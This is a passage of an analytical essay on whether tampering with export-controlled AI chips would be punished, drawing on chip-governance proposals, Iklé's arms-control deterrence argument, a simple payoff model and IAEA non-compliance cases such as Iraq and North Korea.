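# Would detected tampering with governed AI chips be punished?

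## Governed AI chips and what counts as tampering

A governed AI chip is a data-centre processor for training or running artificial intelligence models that is subject to rules on its location, ownership or use, with some way to check compliance. The rules may come from a government that licensed the chip's export or, in proposals that no state has yet adopted, from an agreement between governments. Tampering means altering the chip, its firmware (built-in low-level software) or its enclosure so that the rules no longer constrain it or nobody can check compliance.

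Some researchers who design these schemes accept that a wealthy state with physical access to a chip and enough time could defeat its safeguards. They rely on inspectors to detect the tampering. Such a scheme deters only violators who expect to be punished if caught, and whether they would be punished depends more on governments than on the chips.

### Why chips are the point of control

Regulators who want to limit or observe the development of powerful AI have reason to focus on computing hardware, which is harder to hide and copy than training data, algorithms or finished models. People can copy all of those and send them abroad in minutes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three useful properties of computing power. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller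 can refuse to supply chips. And it is quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model gives a rough measure of what the model can do.

Very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI processors need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore require the same security features in every leading AI chip. This was the idea's political appeal in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and detailed proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It listed Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan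 as the partners the United States would most need.

The control is already incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller firms and unknown owners. Manufacturing may also become less concentrated before governed chips are in wide use. Ansari reports an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would need about four more years to spread widely. Retrofitting might shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two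 years and fit it to chips already in use.

### What tampering consists of

CNAS sketched a chip with a hardened security module that checks that the chip's firmware is genuine and current before letting the chip work. The module could also require an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. In other designs, the chip reports its location or how much work it has done. To prove its location, a chip exchanges coded messages with servers at known places, which time its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip is near. To show how much work it has done, a chip could use counters like those already in Nvidia's H100 processor, which track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption.

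Each of these checks has a weakness. A chip signs its messages with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer for the chip from a different location. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem for remote location checks. Ansari rates the counters the weakest option against a determined adversary because Nvidia made them for debugging and firmware can access them. Where a separate guard processor watches the AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure, an attacker must first open the enclosure without leaving a mark.

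Some related offences are not tampering. A reseller who ships an intact chip to a prohibited buyer breaks export law without altering the hardware. An operator who refuses to admit inspectors may breach an agreement even if no chip has been altered. The distinction affects what investigators have to look for, because a smuggled chip is missing from where it should be, while a tampered chip may sit in its declared rack and send reports that show nothing wrong.

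### Preventing tampering, or making it visible

Tamper-proof hardware would keep an attacker out, while tamper-evident hardware lets a capable attacker in but keeps a trace that an inspector can find later, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. CNAS treated tamper evidence as the more attainable next step, sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally, and full tamper-proofing as a later goal that would make visits less necessary. Some designs add a tamper response, which erases the hardware's keys or disables it after an intrusion.

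The value of tamper evidence depends on the adversary. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper evidence is most useful in the covert setting, where the violator wants to keep looking compliant and loses something if an inspector finds it. An openly hostile owner has already decided to break with the supplier, so they have no reason to care about leaving evidence.

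Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware, and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The history of secure hardware supports aiming to detect tampering rather than prevent it. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, a protected compartment inside its processors, with published attacks including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, even though Intel had ample money and strong reasons to secure it. A state could put far more money and time into breaking such hardware. Scher and Thiergart assume adversaries like this, and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand them. They put more weight on access, because inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras can often substitute for technology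 that is not ready.

Inspection needs no scientific advance, although it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. It is popular among people who draft AI agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include kill-switches. The drawback is that whoever reads a chip's record of tampering is left to enforce the rules, which a chip that nobody could alter would do automatically.

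### Two legal settings

Inspectors could find tampering under a national export licence or under an international agreement on AI, though no such agreement exists yet. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. Its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict AI chips above set levels of performance, and its Entity List names organisations that exporters may not freely supply. Chinese customers can still buy some restricted chips under licence. The most advanced of these in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

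Much of what BIS cares about happens after the sale, including who ends up with the chip, where it operates and what it runs. Ansari points out that the export controls provide no way to check any of this. Governed chips would provide one. CNAS suggested linking a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence, at first through a firmware update, and Congress has taken up location checks in the Chip Security Act.

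The likely violators are companies. A reseller might disable location reporting before passing chips to a forbidden buyer. A data-centre operator might buy chips lawfully and later alter them to serve customers whom the licence excludes. BIS can act against either on its own authority if the firm is within reach of American law or needs American supplies. It is harder to punish the government of the country where the chips are located (the host government), which may have ordered the tampering, or learned of it and done nothing. BIS has no practical way to fine a foreign state. It can stop approving exports to the country, but the president and Congress would have to decide on anything harsher.

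Under an international agreement, the violator would be a government that joined and then altered chips in its own facilities, or let a national company do so. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. The agreement's text would determine who could act on a violation. The designs Ansari surveys include an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and operating licences that need approval from all or most of a group of governments. An agency like the IAEA would probably make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations. States would then have to decide how to respond, and they might do nothing.

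An American chip in a foreign data centre could fall under both settings. BIS could then withdraw a licence while the treaty body was still arguing over its finding. The accused state would surely point out that BIS was punishing it on behalf of one country.

Research on AI agreements has concentrated on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and the technical mechanisms, and they study only the mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart also leave out enforcement, and assume strong political will for cooperation. This focus is sensible for engineers, but readers learn a good deal about how inspectors might catch a state and very little about what would happen to it afterwards.

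### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

As of December 2026, no international agreement penalizes tampering with AI chips. The closest thing to a first step is a set of announcements by the United States and China.

The first came at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both and gave November as the date of the next round. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI".

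Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that neither government had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* likewise found no major breakthrough, though analysts there saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. One government could presumably use the channel to accuse the other of tampering, but nothing in the published wording would oblige the accused government to reply.

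The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, and added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a precise version of that agreement would cover how armed forces use AI, not who owns chips or whether they can alter them.

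The two presidents also disagree about AI regulation itself. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The firmest step that week was a unilateral one by the Commerce Department, which further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting. The restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

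### The remedies

From here on, we assume that inspectors have reliably detected tampering, meaning that the trace is real and they know whose chip it is. If the evidence were doubtful, a state that wanted to avoid a quarrel would have a reason not to act and could ask for another inspection. The accused could encourage the delay by blaming a broken seal on rough shipping or a careless repair.

With a sound finding in hand, governments and chip suppliers could turn to the following remedies.

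| Remedy | What it takes away | Who can apply it | How fast it acts, once someone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the chips | The computing power of the tampered chips, or of the violator's other governed chips | Whoever holds the licence keys: a chipmaker, a regulator or a group of governments | At once by direct command; at the next renewal if they withhold an operating licence |
| Supply denial | Further chips, chipmaking equipment, parts and servicing | The few supplier states and their firms | At once for new orders; slowly for a violator with large stocks |
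| Penalties on firms | Money and export privileges | BIS and the courts, or their counterparts abroad | Months to years |
| Economic sanctions | Trade, finance and assets well beyond chips | Single governments, coalitions or the UN Security Council | Days to impose; months or years to hurt |
| Suspending or leaving the agreement | The other parties' restraint, and any benefits of membership | The other state parties | After any notice period in the text |
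| Force | The data centre itself | States with the military means | Hours to days |

Ansari considers export controls deployable today but judges that off-switches built into the hardware still need research and development. Many states would also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable remotely.

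## Why being caught may not deter

These remedies can deter a government only if it expects someone to use them. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made that argument about nuclear weapons in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* (1961).

The debate at the time was about a nuclear test ban and focused on how to detect secret tests. In March 1961, Fisk wrote to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, listing matters to study, including the "degree of control" that would deter a violator. Iklé objected that a government planning to cheat also thinks about what will happen after it is discovered. A high chance of detection will not stop it if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

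A state caught tampering with governed chips might try to deter punishment by threatening to cut off exports that the other side needs, or get around it by renting computing power in a third country. If it had already trained the model it wanted, it might also accept the loss of its chips.

### The responses Iklé weighed

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001), the defence researcher Brad Roberts recounts that Iklé doubted any outrage abroad over a violation would quickly lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator. Iklé also expected people to forget the violation. To provoke even temporary outrage, the injured country would need evidence that the public accepted as authoritative and impartial.

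Iklé saw some use in political and economic sanctions, mainly against cautious governments, since more adventurous ones would be more likely to put up with them. Sanctions are also hard to maintain, because the injured country has other business with the violator and may come to care more about that business than about a violation it can no longer prevent. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé thought such sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

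Iklé divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. If the Soviet Union had broken a test ban, for example, the United States could have resumed its own tests. A government that expects only a restorative response has little to lose by cheating, an outlook Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". It gets ahead if nobody catches it or nobody responds, and otherwise it returns to where it started.

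A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé had in mind a lasting change of policy, in which the injured country would conclude that the violator was hostile, give up negotiated restraint and spend more on arms. Over the years, the violator might lose far more than it had gained by cheating. Iklé expected this prospect to deter better than restoration, but a country that threatens it must visibly be ready for a "double sacrifice" of a larger defence budget and the risk of a faster arms race. He was pessimistic that Cold War governments would manage it.

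If a party violated a chip agreement, the others could respond restoratively, by resuming whatever training or chip production they had given up, or punitively, by refusing to sell the violator chips that it could have bought as a compliant member.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple model shows how much depends on the chance of punishment. Measure every outcome against compliance, so that complying is worth zero. A violation that goes unpunished is worth a gain, G. Inspectors detect it with probability p. Once they have, a penalty follows with probability q, the enforcement probability, so the violator suffers the penalty with probability pq. A punished violator keeps a share r of the gain and loses a further amount L, which leaves it with rG − L. Its expected payoff from violating is therefore

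(1 − pq)G + pq(rG − L)

which simplifies to

G − pq[(1 − r)G + L].

Violating pays less than complying only when this is below zero, that is, when

**pq[(1 − r)G + L] > G.**

A purely restorative response, Iklé's "heads you lose, tails we're even," strips the violator of its whole gain (r = 0) and does nothing more (L = 0). The condition then becomes pqG > G, which is impossible because pq is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Even if detection and enforcement were both certain, the violator would only break even.

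The result depends on the violator not minding the loss of the agreement. If a state valued the other side's restraint, losing it would add to L. The same response can therefore deter a government that wanted the agreement but fail to deter one that signed reluctantly.

Suppose the gain is 10 units, a punished violator keeps half of it, and inspectors catch nine violations in ten. The table gives the further loss needed to make cheating unprofitable at different values of p and q.

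| Detection probability (p) | Enforcement probability (q) | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 106.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 96.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 95.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 17.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.35 |

If only one detection in ten leads to a penalty, the violator must lose more than ten times what it stood to gain. Better inspection barely reduces this necessary loss. Raising p, the probability of detection, from 0.9 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of escape and might take years of engineering. Yet it lowers the necessary loss only from about 106 to about 96. Doubling q, the probability that a detection is punished, from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the necessary loss by more than half. The two probabilities have the same weight in the formula, but p is already close to 1, so it has much less room to rise than q.

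The share of the gain that the violator keeps, r, also has less proportional effect on the threshold when q is low. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, confiscating the entire gain instead of none of it lowers the threshold from about 111 to about 101. At q = 0.9, it lowers the threshold from about 12.3 to 2.3. With AI, r may be close to 1, because a government that loses its chips can keep copies of the models it trained on them.

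Setting a very large L to make up for a low q makes the threat less believable, because a harsher penalty usually does more harm to the government imposing it. If a government expects tampering to win it a decisive lead in AI, it is hard to think of a penalty, short of war, that is ten times as large as that gain and that anyone would carry out.

The model understates the value of inspections by treating the gain from cheating, G, as fixed. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an earlier formal treatment of the problem, allowed verification to change the value of cheating as well as the chance of detecting it. A violator who has to hide from inspectors may need to work slowly or on a small scale, which reduces G. Inspections also benefit states that comply. Antonia Chayes, writing after the attacks of September 2001 in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*,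 says verification should both deter would-be violators and reassure everyone else. A state that learns of a violation early enough can stop restraining itself, even if it punishes nobody.

### Why the enforcement probability may be low

Punishing a violator also hurts the punisher. A government that bans chip sales reduces its own firms' revenue, and one that imposes sanctions may face retaliation. By the time the penalty is due, the threat has already failed to prevent the violation. Carrying it out is certain to harm the punisher now and may help only later, by discouraging the next violator.

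Other states share that benefit whether or not they helped to produce it. As a result, once a treaty is in place, attention moves elsewhere and governments hope that someone else will deal with any trouble, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes. Roberts found that distance makes this worse. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

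The disarmament of Germany after the First World War shows enforcement weakening over time. The United States was responsible for many of the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, but its Senate rejected the treaty, leaving Britain and France to enforce them. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how the two allies increasingly disagreed. France wanted the strictest implementation, Britain had some sympathy for German complaints, and the German government exploited the difference. When inspectors found violations, Germany complied as little as it could or played the matter down. It complied more when the allies acted together, and the threat of occupation worked best, although it may have fed German resentment of the treaty. By 1927 both allies were tired of enforcing the limits. When Hitler openly renounced them in 1935, Britain and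 France only protested.

Koch and colleagues compare this case with those of Iraq, North Korea and an illegal Soviet radar. In three of the four, the violator generally cared much more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it, and Koch and colleagues think this imbalance may be the most important factor. The radar case is closest to Iklé's scenario, because the Soviet Union built the radar even though it was likely to be detected, expecting a reaction it could accept. Somebody cheated in all four cases, so they cannot show how often fear of a penalty kept a government from cheating. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that arms agreements nobody has violated are rare.

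Some governments also hold back from punishing violations in order to preserve the agreement itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after an opponent has broken them. The institute gives little weight to a good reason for hesitating, which is that an agreement the other side mostly keeps may be worth more than punishing one breach. A violator who expects this reasoning can keep each breach small to avoid punishment.

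### Making the threat believable

One way to raise q is to make the penalty automatic, so that nobody has to decide to impose it. For example, a chip's operating licence can lapse unless someone renews it, and the snapback procedure restores sanctions unless the UN Security Council votes to keep them lifted. But somebody still has to start the process by declaring a violation, and they may be reluctant to do so. States must also apply the restored sanctions, and some may refuse. Automatic penalties also create a problem during negotiations, because a government that fears a false alarm will ask for a higher standard of proof or a way to stop the process.

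Governments can also commit themselves in advance. Koch and colleagues advise the United States to work out the most likely violations and its responses before entering an agreement, and never to draw a red line it is not prepared to enforce. They concede that a government may be reluctant to reveal that it is preparing for a treaty partner to cheat. Governments may also fail to keep public promises. In 1992 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace, language that signalled a readiness to use force. Roberts recounts that within a few years they were divided over Iraq, and some of them put the oil trade ahead of disarmament.

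Reputation is a more general reason to punish. A state that lets one violation pass invites others, so it may accept a loss today to make its later threats believable. Roberts warned that others would learn from failure in Iraq and North Korea that arms control was a "paper tiger". But reputation is a weak motive where many states share responsibility, because none of them bears the whole blame for doing nothing. Punishing a small country also shows observers very little about what a government would do to a large one.

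### Roberts's reassessment in 2001

Opponents of arms control sometimes quote Iklé's title as if its question had no answer, to support their claim that agreements between military rivals are either unnecessary or a delusion. Roberts points out that Iklé meant the question seriously and proposed a "program to deter evasion". Forty years after Iklé, Roberts asked whether the pessimism was still justified.

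Much had improved since Iklé wrote. He was writing mainly about one proposed treaty, and the United States had since joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle disputes and accusations. Governments had learned more about when sanctions work and how to target them, for instance at individual companies. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in moving its leaders. The major powers broadly agreed that the treaties were valuable, and the worst violators were fairly isolated states rather than rival superpowers.

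Other changes had made enforcement harder. A nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't, but biological research is legal if it is defensive and illegal if it is offensive, and some of this work takes place in private facilities. Chips raise the same difficulty because lawful and forbidden training runs use the same hardware. America's partners had also come to distrust its evidence after it made several accusations that it failed to substantiate to their satisfaction. Roberts adds that some of them must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

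Sometimes even a restorative response was no longer possible. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them because Russia had broken the ban. Defences against such weapons had become more important options instead, as had pre-emptive strikes on countries without a large nuclear arsenal. A party to an AI agreement could face a similar problem if it had closed factories or dispersed its engineers to comply, because it could not quickly get them back.

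Iklé imagined governments acting as single units while others watched. By 2001, Roberts saw legislatures, companies, campaign groups and the media taking part in disputes over compliance, though few of them helped. Groups that favoured arms control tended to avoid discussing violations for fear of discrediting treaties, while opponents treated every allegation as proof that treaties were foolish.

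Roberts concluded that the problem had changed "hardly at all", although the setting had changed fundamentally. Few determined violators had been brought back into compliance without a change of regime. The main alternative to joint action was for the United States to enforce the rules alone, which might reassure its allies but would anger other governments and make the next coalition harder to assemble.

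### Müller on the need for united powers

The German political scientist Harald Müller has studied the same problem with a focus on multilateral institutions. Roberts cites his 2000 article "Compliance Politics" on Washington's preference for enforcing treaties unilaterally once it takes an interest in them. Müller later considered the hardest case, a world without nuclear weapons, where a single cheat could gain enormous power. According to HSFK's *What if...?*, a summary of his 2009 report from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, he argues that such a world would be safer than the present one only if violations were always detected in time and had grievous consequences for the violator. Detection must come before the violator finishes building its weapon, because it could then use the weapon to deter punishment.

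By this standard, detection has advanced further than enforcement. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Krass already described a very wide gap between the technical means of verification and the political will to go with them. He gave a reason to expect the gap to last, which is that engineers do not lose the solution to a technical problem, while political progress can reverse almost overnight. In the formula, this means that p tends to rise while q fluctuates.

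Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, found much the same pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They judged its tools for ensuring compliance to be in relatively good shape but called enforcement "a weak spot", because divisions in the IAEA's Board of Governors and the Security Council can block a determined response. They are less pessimistic about the institutions than Iklé or Roberts, and consider the systems for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely functional and able to adapt, but bad at handling a split among the great powers.

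Iklé worried about whether the injured country would accept the burden of responding. Wunderlich and colleagues put more weight on whether the leading powers act together, which they conclude matters more to an agreement's success than its type or structure. They think the United States, China and Russia now care more about their positions in their rivalry than about upholding arms control. A chip agreement would need at least the United States and China to enforce it, and those two also have the most to gain from breaking it.

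## Nuclear violations found by the IAEA and what followed

The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with more proven violators than any other arms control body, and the consequences have ranged from a polite acknowledgement to invasion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to show that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015), a study of how the agency handles violations, the agency's staff had reported eight countries to its governing board by 2015, and the board found six of them in non-compliance. In June 2025 the board found one of the six, Iran, in non-compliance for a second time.

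### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the formal procedure, except for the fifth step below, which comes from the UN Charter.

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it at once.
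4. The Board reports the case to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.
5. The Council decides what to do, if anything. It can ignore the report, issue a statement or demand cooperation. It can also impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the first four steps are legally binding because the Statute uses the word "shall" for them. In practice, though, people exercise discretion at every stage. An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the plant's operator about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the head of the safeguards department and then to the Director General, who may call in the country's ambassador before telling the Board. Staff prefer to settle things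 quietly to avoid embarrassing an innocent state, or the agency itself if it has made a mistake.

Early evidence can also be slight. Findlay recounts that North Korea's declaration first differed from the inspectors' findings by 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams the agency technically counted as a discrepancy. One inspector, Olli Heinonen, thought the North Koreans were hiding more. The staff argued about it at length before telling the Director General.

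Governments have never agreed on what non-compliance is. The treaty does not contain the word, and the agency's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which is circular. Findlay thinks states prefer this vagueness because they know others could use a precise rule against them. The standard safeguards agreement also softens the Statute by providing that the Board "may" report a state when inspectors cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

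Article XII.C also sets no deadline for reporting. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but didn't report it to the Council until February 2006. It delayed again in 2025, this time for fifteen months. The UK government's statement to the Board, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), acknowledged that the Statute required a report and that the resolution postponed deciding when to send it and what to include. A chip agreement that copied the mandatory wording without adding deadlines could lead to the same delays.

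Findlay opposes making the process automatic. He argues that most cases are ambiguous at first and that diplomats need room to offer solutions nobody foresaw when the rules were written. That flexibility did help with governments that wanted to disclose their violations, but it also gave other governments time, which Iran used to build centrifuges.

The Board has few penalties of its own. It can withdraw the agency's technical help, ask for equipment back or suspend a state's membership rights. In June 1994 it cut off most assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. Findlay says the Board usually avoids such steps for fear that the state will leave.

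The Board's members have also become more divided. Support for a finding of non-compliance fell from 31 votes for Iraq in 1991 to 28 for North Korea in 1993, 22 for Iran in 2005 and 17 for Syria in 2011. Findlay saw this as evidence that the Board was growing more political. The decline has since stopped. The finding against Iran received 19 votes in June 2025, and the resolution to report Iran to the Security Council received 23 in September 2026. But Russia and China, which voted to report Iran in 2006, opposed both the 2025 and 2026 resolutions.

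### The findings and their consequences

| State and date of finding | What came to light | Discovery to finding | Finding to penalty | Penalty | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Secret uranium enrichment and work on a weapon | Weeks | None: an embargo was already in force | Embargo until 2003, forced dismantling, later invasion | Ended in 1991 |
| Romania, June 1992 | About 100 milligrams of plutonium, separated in 1985 | Months | No penalty | None | Already over |
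| North Korea, April 1993 | Plutonium records that did not add up; refusal of a special inspection | About 9 months | 13½ years | Council sanctions from October 2006 | Frozen 1994–2002, then six nuclear tests |
| Libya, March 2004 | Secret enrichment equipment and a weapon design | 3 months | No penalty | None | Dismantled |
| Iran, September 2005 | Undeclared enrichment and other work over 18 years | 3 years | 15 months | Council sanctions from December 2006 | Grew until 2013; limited by the 2015 deal |
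| Syria, June 2011 | A probable undeclared reactor | Nearly 4 years | No Council penalty | Israel had bombed the building in 2007 | Ended by the bombing |
| Iran, June 2025 | Undeclared material and activities at old sites | About 6 years | 1 day to attack; 3 months to UN sanctions | Israeli and American strikes; restored sanctions | Three plants destroyed or badly damaged; uranium unaccounted for |

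Romania and Libya are the easy cases, because both governments came forward themselves. Romania's post-communist leaders disclosed an experiment conducted under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and invited inspectors to examine it. The Director General reported it to the Board orally, after it was settled. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003, after secret talks with Washington and London and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. The Board told the Council about both cases for information only, and the Council welcomed Libya's decision.

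Both cases show that a finding need not lead to punishment when the violator has already stopped. Under a chip agreement, the prospect of avoiding punishment could similarly give a new government, or one that discovers tampering by its own companies, a reason to report the tampering. Neither case shows how the agency would treat a government that denied everything.

### Iraq: disarmed after defeat

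Iraq had already lost a war when inspectors discovered its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA had inspected the country's declared nuclear sites for years without noticing anything seriously wrong. The Security Council had imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after the Iraqi army had been driven out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and made relief from the embargo conditional on compliance.

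The IAEA nearly missed Iraq's nuclear programme again after the war. David Kay, an American inspector, recalled that if the report on the first post-war inspection had been written in the agency's usual style, it would have said that the team had seen everything and that the Iraqis had nothing. In June, the second team chased a convoy of lorries carrying enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. In July, the Board found Iraq in non-compliance by 31 votes to one, with three abstentions. It was the Board's first finding of non-compliance against any country.

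Iraq, then a member of the Board, cast the only vote against. As Findlay explains, the Council had anticipated interference from Iraq and its supporters on the Board, so it gave the task of disarming Iraq to the Director General personally instead of to the agency. A chip agreement would have the same problem on a larger scale, since the United States and China would surely both want seats on any board that judged violations.

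Over the next few years, inspectors removed Iraq's weapons-usable uranium and destroyed the weapons programme's buildings and equipment. By 1997 the agency's staff no longer believed that Iraq had a secret programme, and they drafted a 95-page report to explain why. The United States and Britain feared the report would sound too positive. Their ambassadors urged the Director General, Hans Blix, to keep to the facts and leave conclusions about compliance to the Council, and an American official made several trips to Vienna to dispute the questions the inspectors wanted to close. Some of this caution was reasonable, since Iraq had lied repeatedly. But a government under sanctions has less reason to comply when it doubts that compliance will end them.

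Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. The inspectors withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive, although they also conclude that Saddam Hussein compromised only when he faced a military threat. The inspectors did not return until November 2002, and the United States and its allies invaded four months later. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

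*Averting Catastrophe* (Kittrie 2007), a law review article on why the treaty was losing its power to deter, credits the inspections with keeping Iraq's nuclear work in check. That seems right, and it is the best result that enforcing the treaty has produced against an unwilling government. But the conditions were unusual. The Council was nearly unanimous, Iraq's army had just been beaten, and the embargo was already in place because of Kuwait, so no government had to decide to start punishing Iraq for its nuclear programme.

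### North Korea: out of the treaty and armed

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing nuclear waste, which could have settled the question. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Council.

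The procedure moved faster here than in any other case involving a defiant government, but the Council's resolution only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. China opposed sanctions and abstained. The General Assembly added a non-binding appeal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect.

The following year, the United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. The planners knew that North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. According to Koch and colleagues, Washington moved from threats to inducements once it had signed. The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, partly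 because of the inducements. The threat of sanctions may have helped too, although the Council had not imposed any.

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again the next month, and the Arms Control Association noted that once more nothing followed. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device and more than thirteen years after the original finding. Kittrie points out that these sanctions were weaker than those the Council had earlier imposed over lesser threats.

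The Council later became much tougher. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of oil. By then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices, and it has gone on building weapons since. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The penalty grew as North Korea's arsenal grew, which is the wrong order for deterrence. The measures might have frightened a government that was still deciding whether to build a bomb, but they had much less effect on one that had tested several and believed it needed them to survive.

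### Syria: bombed first, reported later

On 6 September 2007, before the IAEA knew there was a case to investigate in Syria, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country. American officials later said it had held a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. President George W. Bush had preferred to expose the reactor and press Syria diplomatically to dismantle it, but the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, would not wait for that.

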